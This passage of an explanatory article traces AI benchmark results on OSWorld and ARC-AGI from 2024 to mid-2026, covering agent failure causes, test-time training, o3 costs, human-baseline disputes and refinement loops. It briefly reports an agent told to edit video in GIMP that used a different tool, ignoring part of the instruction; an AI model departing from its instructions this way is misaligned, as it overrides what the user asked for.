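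Some tasks were easier for the agents than for the students, such as logging the computer's activity for 30 seconds or force-quitting a frozen program. A model that knows the right command can finish these in a few steps. In another, the agent was told to cut a section out of a video using GIMP but used a command-line video tool instead. Xie and colleagues list this as a task on which agents outperform people, but note that the agent ignored part of the instruction.

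### Why the agents failed

Xie and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to weak GUI grounding and a lack of operational knowledge. GUI grounding means finding where on the screen to perform an intended action, such as which pixel to click. Operational knowledge means knowing how a program works, such as which menu contains a function.

The OSWorld paper examined 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V agents and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75%. The comments in the agents' code often described a sensible plan, but the coordinates were wrong. One wrong click could open an unrelated window or pop-up, and the agent often couldn't find its way back. In other attempts, the agent kept clicking the same wrong spot until it ran out of steps.

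Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had similar trouble. It rivalled GPT-4V on ordinary benchmarks but scored 3 to 8 points lower on OSWorld. Its plans were reasonable, but it mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C and tried to select a file by double-clicking, which opens it.

The chief example of missing knowledge, a request to reduce the brightness of an image in GIMP, looks more like a grounding failure. Xie and colleagues write that the agent didn't know which menu to use and tried entries at random. But in the log they published, the agent opened the Colors menu and looked for the Brightness-Contrast entry, which it named correctly. It then guessed the entry's position by assuming that menu items were 28 pixels apart, and repeatedly opened the wrong one. The example shows how hard it is to separate the two causes.

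But better grounding alone would not have closed the gap. The accessibility tree gives each element's position as text, which spares the model most of the work of finding things in an image, yet GPT-4 still failed almost 88% of the tasks with it. Set-of-Mark boxes, which were also meant to help models locate elements, slightly lowered GPT-4V's score compared with the plain screenshot and tree. Xie and colleagues suspect that a spreadsheet has too many cells for the boxes to be useful, and that some tasks require clicks at points that no box marks.

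The GPT-4V agent's success depended on how the windows were arranged on the screen. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which the agent did relatively well, succeeding 50.8% of the time, and moved the window, shrank it, or covered the screen with unrelated programs before the agent started. The success rate fell to between 15.0% and 36.5%, depending on the change. The agent could sometimes switch to the right window, but it didn't manage to enlarge a window that was too small.

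## 2024: test-time training, o3 and ARC-AGI-1

The language models that failed most OSWorld tasks in 2024 also did badly on the first ARC, by then renamed ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for commercial models that were asked directly for the answer grid. On the semi-private puzzles, GPT-4o scored 5%, Google's Gemini 1.5 4.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14%.

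Chollet and colleagues believed that scaling up models had improved skill at particular tasks while generality stayed "roughly static", and that progress towards general intelligence had stalled between 2020 and early 2024. ARC Prize often pointed out that four years of scaling had taken OpenAI's models from 0% (GPT-3) to only 5% (GPT-4o). Claude's 14% makes the trend look less flat, but it was still far below the 33% that Chollet and colleagues give as the best contest score before 2024.

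GPT-4o also did better when it wrote programs to solve the puzzles than when it was asked for the output grid directly. Ryan Greenblatt had it write thousands of Python programs per puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model debug the most promising ones. His system scored 43% on the semi-private set, more than eight times GPT-4o's direct score. This was still program search, with a language model replacing the hand-written library. Chollet and colleagues estimated that it could reach 85% by trying about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

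### How test-time training works

A language model normally answers with the weights it had after training. Test-time training briefly updates those weights on the examples from the puzzle the model is solving. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman used this method on ARC in 2023. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues published a version in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) and measured what each part contributes.

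A typical puzzle has only three examples, which is very little to train on. The method therefore multiplies them:

1. **Make practice puzzles.** The program hides the "after" grid of example 3 and asks the model to predict it from examples 1 and 2. It then does the same for examples 1 and 2. This gives three small puzzles with known answers, and changing the order of the examples gives more.
2. **Vary them.** The program rotates or reflects all the grids in a practice puzzle, or swaps colours throughout. A rule such as "extend each line to the edge" still holds after a quarter turn. Akyürek and colleagues used up to 250 practice puzzles for each real one.
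3. **Update the weights.** The model trains briefly on the practice puzzles. To save computation, the program trains only a small add-on set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, and starts a new one for each real puzzle.
4. **Predict.** The updated model answers several rotated and reflected versions of the real test.
5. **Undo and vote.** The program turns each answer back to the original orientation. It keeps the three most common answers from each kind of rotation or reflection, pools them, and submits the two most common overall.

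In symbols, a puzzle has K examples, each a pair of grids (x, y). The practice puzzle that hides the answer to example j is:

> dⱼ = (all pairs (xₖ, yₖ) with k ≠ j; question xⱼ; answer yⱼ)

Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the total loss:

> Σₜ Σⱼ L(t(dⱼ); θ)

Here t runs over the rotations, reflections and colour swaps, and the loss L is large when the model gives the correct grids a low probability. The calculation does not use the answer to the real test.

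Akyürek and colleagues tried the method on 80 public evaluation puzzles, using a small language model with one billion weights. Test-time training raised the number of solved puzzles about sixfold. Removing the rotations, reflections and colour swaps reduced the number solved by 55%. Training on single before-and-after pairs instead of practice puzzles reduced it by 38%, and sharing one adapter among all the puzzles reduced it by 24%. A model three times as large did no better after test-time training, so adaptation partly compensated for the smaller model's size on these puzzles.

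The models also had to be trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles before the test. One public collection contains 400,000. ARC scores are not adjusted for this training or for the hand-written libraries used in earlier contests.

Test-time training raised the score of a prepared model with eight billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 public evaluation puzzles. With a better-prepared model and a program-writing system added, the score reached about 62%. Akyürek and colleagues describe this as matching average human performance, since LeGris and colleagues had measured 60.2% for people with two tries. The match holds only for the public set, because the combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private puzzles differ more from the training material. They also acknowledge that they tuned the method on the 80 public puzzles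 and that the underlying model might have seen public puzzles before. ARC Prize treats a gap of more than 10 points between the two sets as a sign of overfitting, and this gap was about 15.

### The 2024 contest

ARC Prize 2024 ran from June to November and drew 1,430 teams. Each entry had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, to solve the 100 private puzzles. A team called the ARChitects won with 53.5%, using test-time training. Cole's team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its code. No team reached the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize.

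Along with test-time training, improvements in hand-built program search contributed to the rise from 33%, and an entry of that kind took third place with 40%. Program search and direct prediction of the output grid tended to solve different puzzles. According to Chollet and colleagues, neither approach scored much above 40% alone, and all the top scores came from combining them.

ARC Prize also ran a leaderboard for systems that used commercial models. It allowed about $10,000 per entry, roughly 1,000 times the contest's computing budget, yet the best score, 53.6%, was almost the same as the contest's. Chollet and colleagues inferred that beating the benchmark might not take massive computation. They also found that 49% of the private puzzles had each been solved by at least one brute-force entry in 2020, so a large part of the test was probably a poor measure of general intelligence.

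In early December 2024, about two weeks before OpenAI announced o3, their report called the unclaimed prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist."

### The o3 preview

In September, OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model trained to write out its reasoning at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview, tested with the same harness as earlier models, scored 18% on the semi-private set, only four points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

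Scores jumped with the next model, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for an early version, now known as o3-preview, at two levels of computation. A sample is one complete attempt at a puzzle.

| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score, 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score, 400 public evaluation puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
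| Tokens per semi-private puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |

Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger run made more attempts rather than longer ones. It used roughly 170 times the computation and scored about 12 points higher on the semi-private set.

OpenAI did not disclose how o3-preview searched for its answers. Chollet guessed that it explored many chains of thought (written-out reasoning steps) while another model judged which were promising. He compared this to the tree search of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. The token counts fit a simpler procedure equally well, in which the model writes independent solutions and submits the most common answer.

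Chollet suggested that o3-preview did a kind of program search, with the programs written in ordinary language. A computer can't test such a program by running it on a puzzle's examples, as it could with Python, so a model has to judge it instead. Chollet warned that these judgements could fail on unfamiliar puzzles.

OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. This broke no rule, because Chollet had made that set for training. But ARC Prize could not tell how much of the score came from the ARC training, because it had no version of the model without that training to test.

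### What the preview cost

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost by multiplying token counts by another model's price. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original figure as $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, which implies about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Knoop thought o1-pro's computation was closer to that of o3-preview, but called it "still a proxy", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro.

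Applying each price to the semi-private token counts gives these approximate costs per puzzle:

| Price used | Per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| o1-pro, March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| o3-pro, December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,600 |

The often-quoted $200 a puzzle was calculated at o1-pro prices. ARC Prize's table still mixes prices, because it lists the six-sample run on the public puzzles at the higher o1-pro rate. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

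### Why the released o3 scored lower

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the model scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. These settings control how long the model reasons and do not correspond to the "low-compute" and "high-compute" runs of December, which differed in the number of samples.

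OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. It had less computation available for each question. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products and had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, although its training data probably included some from the web. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and ARC Prize's results do not separate their effects.

Missing answers also affected the results. At medium effort, o3 returned answers for 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high effort it returned only 37, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because o3 tended to finish the easier puzzles first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%.

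### Whether o3 passed people

Claims that o3 "passed humans" on ARC-AGI-1 refer to the preview, and their truth depends on the human figure.

| Human figure | Human score | o3-preview, 6 / 1,024 samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average online worker, public evaluation set, two tries | 60.2% | 82.8% / 91.5% | o3-preview higher |
| The same, three tries | 64.2% | 82.8% / 91.5% | o3-preview higher |
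| At least one of about ten workers, same set, two tries | 97.8% | 82.8% / 91.5% | People higher |
| Average online worker, training set, three tries | 76.2% | None published | No fair test, since o3-preview trained on most of the set |
| ARC Prize's target | 85% | 75.7% / 87.5%, semi-private set | Higher only with 1,024 samples |
| Two early testers, private set | 97% and 98% | 75.7% / 87.5%, semi-private set | People higher |

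The 83.8% that Johnson and colleagues found on 40 training puzzles has the same problem as the 76.2%.

The comparison with the average online worker is the soundest, because o3-preview and the workers were tested on the same 400 puzzles. Some conditions favoured the workers. LeGris and colleagues told them after each try whether they were right and, for puzzles with several test grids, scored only the first. The study's most optimistic adjustment for people who dropped out raises the two-try average only to 65.4%, well below o3-preview's score. But a third of the participants solved every puzzle they tried, usually five, so many people might have matched o3-preview on a longer test.

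The comparison with the two early testers is weaker because they worked on different puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues suspected that the evaluation sets were not equally hard for people. Even so, a gap of about ten points suggests that an able, patient person still did better than o3-preview at its most expensive setting. At medium effort, the released o3 probably scored below even the average worker, if the semi-private puzzles are about as hard as the public ones.

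### Chollet's reading and the doubts

Chollet described o3-preview as "a genuine breakthrough". In his view, earlier language models stored millions of small programs and, when prompted, retrieved one and applied it. They failed on ARC, he argued, because a new puzzle needs a new combination of programs. He thought o3 could make such combinations while working on a puzzle.

He also wrote that "architecture is everything" and that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computation. This slightly overstates the case, because Greenblatt had raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% without changing the model, by sampling thousands of programs and checking them. Greenblatt's result does support the narrower claim that searching during the test leads to much higher ARC scores than giving a single quick answer.

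Chollet did not consider o3 artificial general intelligence (AGI). Even with 1,024 samples, it failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find very easy, and he expected it to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He noted that o3 depended on examples of reasoning written and labelled by human experts, so it had not learned to search by itself in the way that AlphaZero taught itself to play board games.

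Other researchers were impressed but more reserved about what the score meant. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, called it "a very impressive leap in performance" in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, but was cautious because outsiders knew so little about how OpenAI's models worked. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction, also found the results impressive, and used her essay *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* to ask what they meant.

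A high score on ARC-AGI-1 was also weaker evidence of general ability than the benchmark's reputation suggested. ARC Prize reported that a large pool of low-compute contest entries could together solve 81% of the private puzzles. No single entry came close to that, and o3-preview was the first single system to get a high score. But the pooled result shows that specialised programs running on modest hardware could already solve most of the test.

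### Scores and costs since then

Commercial models caught up with the preview within a year. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports scores of about 68% at $1 a puzzle for xAI's Grok 4 and 65.7% at $0.51 for OpenAI's GPT-5. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% at $0.49, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports 97.5% for Anthropic's model. AnotherWrapper's model ranking, *ARC-AGI*, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 98.5%. On a set of 100 puzzles, these scores differ by at most one puzzle, so the benchmark no longer separates the leading models.

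These scores are level with those of the two early testers. Claude Opus 5 failed only four or five of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, depending on its reasoning setting. That is slightly better than the 97.8% solved by at least one of about ten people within two tries. But the puzzles have been online since 2019, so the model may have been trained on them.

Gemini 3 Pro scored about 75%, roughly matching o3-preview's six-sample result from eleven months earlier. The cost per puzzle fell about 55-fold over that time if o3-preview cost $27, or about 400-fold if it cost $200. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 98% at almost the same cost as Gemini 3 Pro. The 1,024-sample run of o3-preview had scored 87.5% at an estimated $4,600 per puzzle, nearly 9,000 times the cost of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

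The sevenfold gap between $27 and $200 comes entirely from the choice of substitute price. Prices are also a poor measure of computation because they include the company's chosen profit or discount. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning, which suggests that later models may have had more practice with ARC. Some of the saving may therefore come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle, but how much can't be determined from prices alone.

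## 2025–2026: ARC-AGI-2 and the dispute over its human score

Chollet and colleagues started work on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC, in late 2021, long before o3-preview did well on the first version. ARC Prize released it in March 2025. The format stayed the same, with two tries at each test grid, but the puzzles are different.

When it announced ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) said it had removed every puzzle solved by an entry in the 2020 contest from the evaluation sets, because those puzzles were open to brute-force search. The new puzzles generally have larger grids and more objects, and the designers tried to give each one a unique rule. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, most puzzles in the first version need only one or two steps of reasoning. Rules in the second version usually have several parts.

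The program that won in 2020 solves 17% of the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% of those in ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize had removed the puzzles that programs of this kind could solve, so the drop is weaker evidence against program search than it looks.

Chollet and colleagues also tried to even out the difficulty of the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets, which now hold 120 puzzles each. They sorted the puzzles so that people's average success rate differs by no more than one percentage point between sets, though the sets may still differ in difficulty for machines.

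### Rules that combine, depend on context or use symbols

The reasoning models of early 2025 could usually find a rule if it applied to the whole grid in the same way, but they had trouble when rules interacted. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each object into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one ended up, so the solver has to place the first four objects before the fifth.

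Models also had difficulty with rules that depend on context. In one puzzle, the solver must extract the shapes and stack them at the left or right side of the grid, depending on the colour of each shape's outline. Models tended to follow surface patterns and miss this condition.

They also failed when a shape stood for something else. In one puzzle, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. The solver must give each of the other shapes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. In this smaller, invented example, R is red, B is blue, G is grey and a dot is an empty cell.

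```
Key                      Shape         Answer
R R R . B B B B B        G G G . .     B B B . .
R . R . B . B . B        G . G G G     B . B B B
R R R . B B B B B        G G G . G     B B B . B
                         . . G G G     . . B B B
```

The red rectangle has one hole and the blue one has two. The grey shape also has two holes, so it turns blue, although its outline looks very different from the blue rectangle's. On the real puzzle, models looked for symmetries and mirror images and noticed which elements connected, but they did not treat the rectangles as a key to the colors.

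### Cost beside the score

With ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize began to publish a cost per task next to every score. The reason was the same as for the contest's limits on computing power, that unlimited search could solve the puzzles without intelligence. ARC Prize started with money as the easiest measure to compare between people and machines. These were the starting figures, with estimates from partial runs marked "est.":

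| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 4% (est.) | $200 |
| o1-pro | about 50% | 1% (est.) | $200 (est.) |
| ARChitects, 2024 contest winner | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |

Most of the $17 cost for people is the fee for turning up. ARC Prize thought the true figure was probably $2 to $5, so any claim that a model is "cheaper than a person" depends a good deal on how the testers paid people.

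The machine scores in the table are too low to rank the systems. Chollet and colleagues treat any score under 5% as probable noise. For example, ARC Prize listed o3-mini (high) at 0.0% in March and 3.0% in May, when it tied for first place with the released o3.

### Testing over 400 people

Human scores for the first ARC came from outside studies of internet workers. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues wanted their own data on the hidden puzzles. Between November 2024 and May 2025 they tested 407 people, mostly at a venue in San Diego. Up to 34 people worked at a time, each alone at a computer.

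Participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, including many that never entered the benchmark, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. The average completion time was 2.7 minutes, though *ARC-AGI-3* later put it at about five minutes, nearly twice as long. Chollet and colleagues note that people could solve many of the old puzzles almost instantly, so either figure is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement's claim that the new version keeps "the same relative ease for humans".

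At least two people had to solve each puzzle, but at this stage solving one test grid within two tries was enough, even though about a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test grid. As a further check, two testers completed every puzzle in the three evaluation sets.

No self-reported trait, such as occupation, programming skill or mathematical background, clearly predicted how well participants did. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving. It might also mean that a short questionnaire measures such traits badly.

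### 100%, 60% or 53%

ARC Prize's leaderboard lists people at 100% on ARC-AGI-2. A re-analysis on LessWrong objects that no individual is known to have scored 100%, and that the figure comparable to a model's score is closer to half that. The same round of testing has produced all of these numbers:

| Human figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of puzzles that at least two people solved, after removal of the others |
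| 75% | Success rate on the final puzzles, aggregated by puzzle |
| 66% | Success rate over attempts at single test grids |
| 62% | Success rate over all attempts, including those at rejected candidates |
| 60% | Average that ARC Prize gave at launch |
| 53% or less | LessWrong estimate for the semi-private set, on which ARC Prize tests commercial models |

In the paper's first version, Chollet and colleagues described the 66% as the share of attempted puzzles that the average test-taker solved, but in the 2026 version they describe it as the share of attempted test grids solved.

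The 53% comes from a chart in the paper that shows how many people solved each puzzle. On average, about 4.8 people solved each semi-private puzzle. Chollet and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that about 9 to 10 people had attempted each puzzle, and 4.8 out of 9 is 53%. According to the re-analysis, the paper's 75% is probably higher because it includes the easier training puzzles.

A 53% average and a 100% panel score are perfectly compatible. Suppose ten people try a puzzle and each has a 0.53 chance of solving it, independently of the others. The panel fails only if nobody solves it or exactly one person does:

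> P(at least two succeed) = 1 − 0.47¹⁰ − 10 × 0.53 × 0.47⁹ ≈ 1 − 0.0005 − 0.0059 ≈ 0.99

The panel would therefore pass about 99% of the puzzles, and removing the ones it failed would raise its score to 100%. A single panel member would still average 53% and have almost no chance of solving all 120.

Real puzzles vary in difficulty, and the rule lets some very hard ones through. If only one person in ten could solve a puzzle, a random panel of ten would include at least two people who could solve it about 26% of the time. According to the re-analysis, more than 300 candidate puzzles failed the test, so the designers often misjudged what people could do. Some puzzles just as hard as those probably passed by luck.

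The 53% is also uncertain because it depends on how many people attempted each puzzle. Dividing the 13,405 attempts by the 1,848 test grids gives about 7.3 attempts per grid, not 9 or 10. If the semi-private puzzles also had 7.3, then 4.8 successes would mean 66%. But the semi-private puzzles may well have had more attempts than the rejected candidates, and the paper says only that between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle. ARC Prize has published the raw results, so counting the attempts could resolve this.

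Participants may also have been able to solve more puzzles than they did. They had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution on top of their attendance fee, so they could earn more by leaving a hard puzzle to look for an easier one. At the median pace of 2.3 minutes per attempt and a 62% success rate, a person earned roughly $1.35 a minute in rewards, so spending fifteen minutes on one puzzle would have meant forgoing about $20. The study also counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a puzzle after a quick look lowered the average as much as trying and failing to solve it.

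The re-analysis also raises the possibility that the average was low because some puzzles have several equally good answers. ARC Prize acknowledges that some puzzles are ambiguous and says this is one reason it allows two tries. But if a large share of the puzzles had three or more valid answers, no solver could reliably reach 90% with two guesses unless it had learned the designers' habits from the public puzzles. AI systems passed 90% in 2026, so most of the human failures probably reflect difficulty or low effort.

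ARC Prize chose the two-person rule to show that ordinary people could solve each puzzle, and it set the limit at two attempts because AI systems get two. The rule is reasonable for that purpose, and the launch table gave the 60% average alongside the 100%. But the leaderboard shows the pooled 100% next to a single model's score, and an average between 53% and 66% is a fairer comparison.

### How a refinement loop works

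In late 2025, the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 came from refinement loops, which propose a solution, check it and revise it. *ARC Prize 2025* calls them the defining theme of the year. A small company, Poetiq, built the best-known one around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes the method, which for a single puzzle goes roughly like this:

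1. The system shows the model the example pairs and asks it to write a program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid.
2. It runs the program on the examples and compares the results with the correct grids.
3. If any cell is wrong, it reports the errors to the model, which rewrites the program.
4. It repeats this until the program fits all the examples or the system gives up.
5. It does the whole thing several times independently, runs the resulting programs on the test grid, and combines their answers.

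The loop has no access to the test answer. It works because the examples provide an exact check, and a model can often repair a wrong program once it is shown where the program failed. A program can still fit every example for the wrong reason, and independent runs help catch such cases. Greenblatt's 2024 system had already used GPT-4o to debug its own programs, but the underlying models had since become much better at it.

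Other loops revise something other than code. Jeremy Berman's system, a runner-up for the 2025 paper prize, evolves instructions in ordinary English. *ARC Prize 2025* also counts test-time training, which revises a model's weights, and the long written reasoning of commercial models as loops. Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle from the first ARC with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the slower Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 to solve it. The label is so broad that it explains little by itself. The exact check on the examples distinguishes Poetiq's version from a model that only rereads its own reasoning.

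An observer objected that Poetiq's system was specific to ARC. The company agreed that the puzzle solver was, but said the larger system behind it was general. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the loops it discusses as domain-specific.

### From 3% to 95%

Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at nearly 40 times the cost. It was still cheaper than Deep Think, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), which gives exact prices for both. ARC Prize's review of the year's results (2025) adds the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed in December.

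| System, late 2025 | Score | Cost per task | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | Model alone |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | Model alone, long reasoning |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 | Model alone, slow mode |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq | 54% | $30.57 | Refinement loop |
| GPT-5.2, highest setting | 52.9% | $1.90 | Model alone |

GPT-5.2 almost matched Poetiq's system at a sixteenth of the price. ARC Prize had predicted that such improvements would move from outside software into the commercial models. The GPT-5.2 result fits that prediction, but its score and price don't show what the model does internally.

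An updated Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes Sol's cost per task as negligible. OpenAI's own table lists GPT-6 Astra at 95.0%. The gap between the two OpenAI models equals three of the 120 puzzles, which could be due to chance.

When AI passed people depends on which human figure is used. AI matched the 53% estimate in December 2025, and by February 2026 it had exceeded every average in the table of human figures, including the 75%. No system has reached 100%. The re-analysis predicted that none would ever score above 95%, and GPT-6 Astra has now reached 95%. Part of the rise may come from training on ARC material.

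The scores that companies report are often based on different puzzles or prompts, which makes them hard to compare. ARC Prize therefore set up ARC Prize Verified, which certifies only results on its hidden puzzles. A panel of academics audits the process, including Melanie Mitchell and Todd Gureckis, a psychologist who co-wrote both earlier studies of how people performed on the first ARC.

In the same announcement, ARC Prize reported its first donations from AI companies, five in all, to help build ARC-AGI-3. It says donations do not influence testing. An organisation that takes money from companies whose products it grades has a conflict of interest, and the panel is a sensible safeguard if it has real access to the tests.

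### The contest and its much lower scores

A team called NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, while commercial models were passing 50%. It finished first among 1,455 teams, ahead of the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. NVARC trained a language model with about four billion parameters on large numbers of artificial puzzles. The team also built on the ARChitects' test-time training from the year before and added components based on a much smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model.

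That network has only seven million parameters, and its paper won the contest's prize for best paper. It starts with a guess at the answer grid and improves it in up to 16 rounds, updating its internal state and then the grid in each round. On its own, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which took third place for papers, has 76,000 parameters and no training before the test. It fits a new network to each puzzle by searching for the shortest description of the grids, and it scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

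The contest's limits explain much of the gap between its scores and commercial ones. An entry gets 12 hours on four modest graphics processors for 240 puzzles, or three minutes each. ARC Prize values this computing time at about $50, or $0.21 a puzzle. As in 2024, entries have no internet access, so they can't call a commercial model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows listed systems to cost up to $10,000 to run. At $77.16 for each of 120 puzzles, Deep Think would have cost about $9,260.

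The two groups also attempt different hidden puzzles, but the contest's private set and the semi-private set are about equally hard for people, so the difference in puzzles probably explains much less than the difference in budgets.

NVARC's system did quite well for its cost, scoring 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at four times the cost. Neither figure includes training, and Gemini, unlike NVARC's system, can do a great deal besides ARC puzzles.

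In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* judged that reaching 85% within the contest's format was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing it efficiently still required new scientific ideas. Within months, commercial systems scored above 90% at low cost. If price is a fair measure of efficiency, these results count against the claim that efficiency required new ideas, but nobody has shown that open software can do the same for $0.21.

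Small systems have kept improving too. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the company's own figures for ARC-AGI-2: about 17% for a 75-million-parameter network it trained from scratch on ARC data, and about 22% for eight such networks together.

AlexNot searches for programs that describe a puzzle's grids as compactly as possible, without using a neural network (Case and Danger, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). It varies and selects candidate programs over many rounds, guided by hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035 each.

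Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores of 2025, but those teams were tested on private puzzles, while anyone can study the public ones when writing detectors. Their combination of AlexNot with NVARC's system is a better test. It scored 31.53% on the 2026 contest leaderboard, which uses the semi-private set. NVARC alone scored 24.03% on the private set, so the difference does not show exactly how much AlexNot added. The result still suggests that hand-built search solves some puzzles that a trained network misses, as it did in 2024.

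The 31.53% score is provisional because final rankings again depend on the private puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 is the last year of the official contest on this benchmark. The best eligible entry will receive $425,000 even if it scores below 85%, and the first to reach 85% will receive another $200,000.

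## October 2024 to mid-2026: desktop scores pass the human figure

OSWorld scores rose over roughly the same period as ARC scores. In October 2024, Anthropic released its first model for operating a computer, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best OSWorld score at the end of that year was around 20%, according to a press release from Simular (2025), a company that builds computer-use agents. By July 2026 the best score was 90.2%.

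The table below lists leading scores and other milestones. "Verified leaderboard" means XLANG Lab's official list for the repaired benchmark, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces with dates and step limits. Most scores reported by the makers themselves come from Steel's OSWorld leaderboard, which collects published results.

| Date | System | Score | Version | Step limit | Source of the score |
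|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, accessibility tree | 12.24% | Original | 15 | Xie and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Best system of the time | about 20% | Original | Not stated | Simular's recollection |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator model | 32.6% | Original | 50 | Paper on Agent S2, a Simular framework |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | Verified | 150 | Verified leaderboard |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Verified | 100 | Anthropic, average of four runs |
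| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, best of ten runs | 69.9% | Verified | 100 | Verified leaderboard |
| October 2025 | OSAgent | 76.26% | Not stated | Not stated | AGI, Inc. |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, best of ten runs | 72.6% | Verified | 100 | Verified leaderboard |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | Verified | 100 | Verified leaderboard |
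| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified | Not stated | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Verified | 100 | Verified leaderboard, average of two runs |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Verified | 100 | Anthropic, average of several runs |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Verified | 100 | Verified leaderboard |

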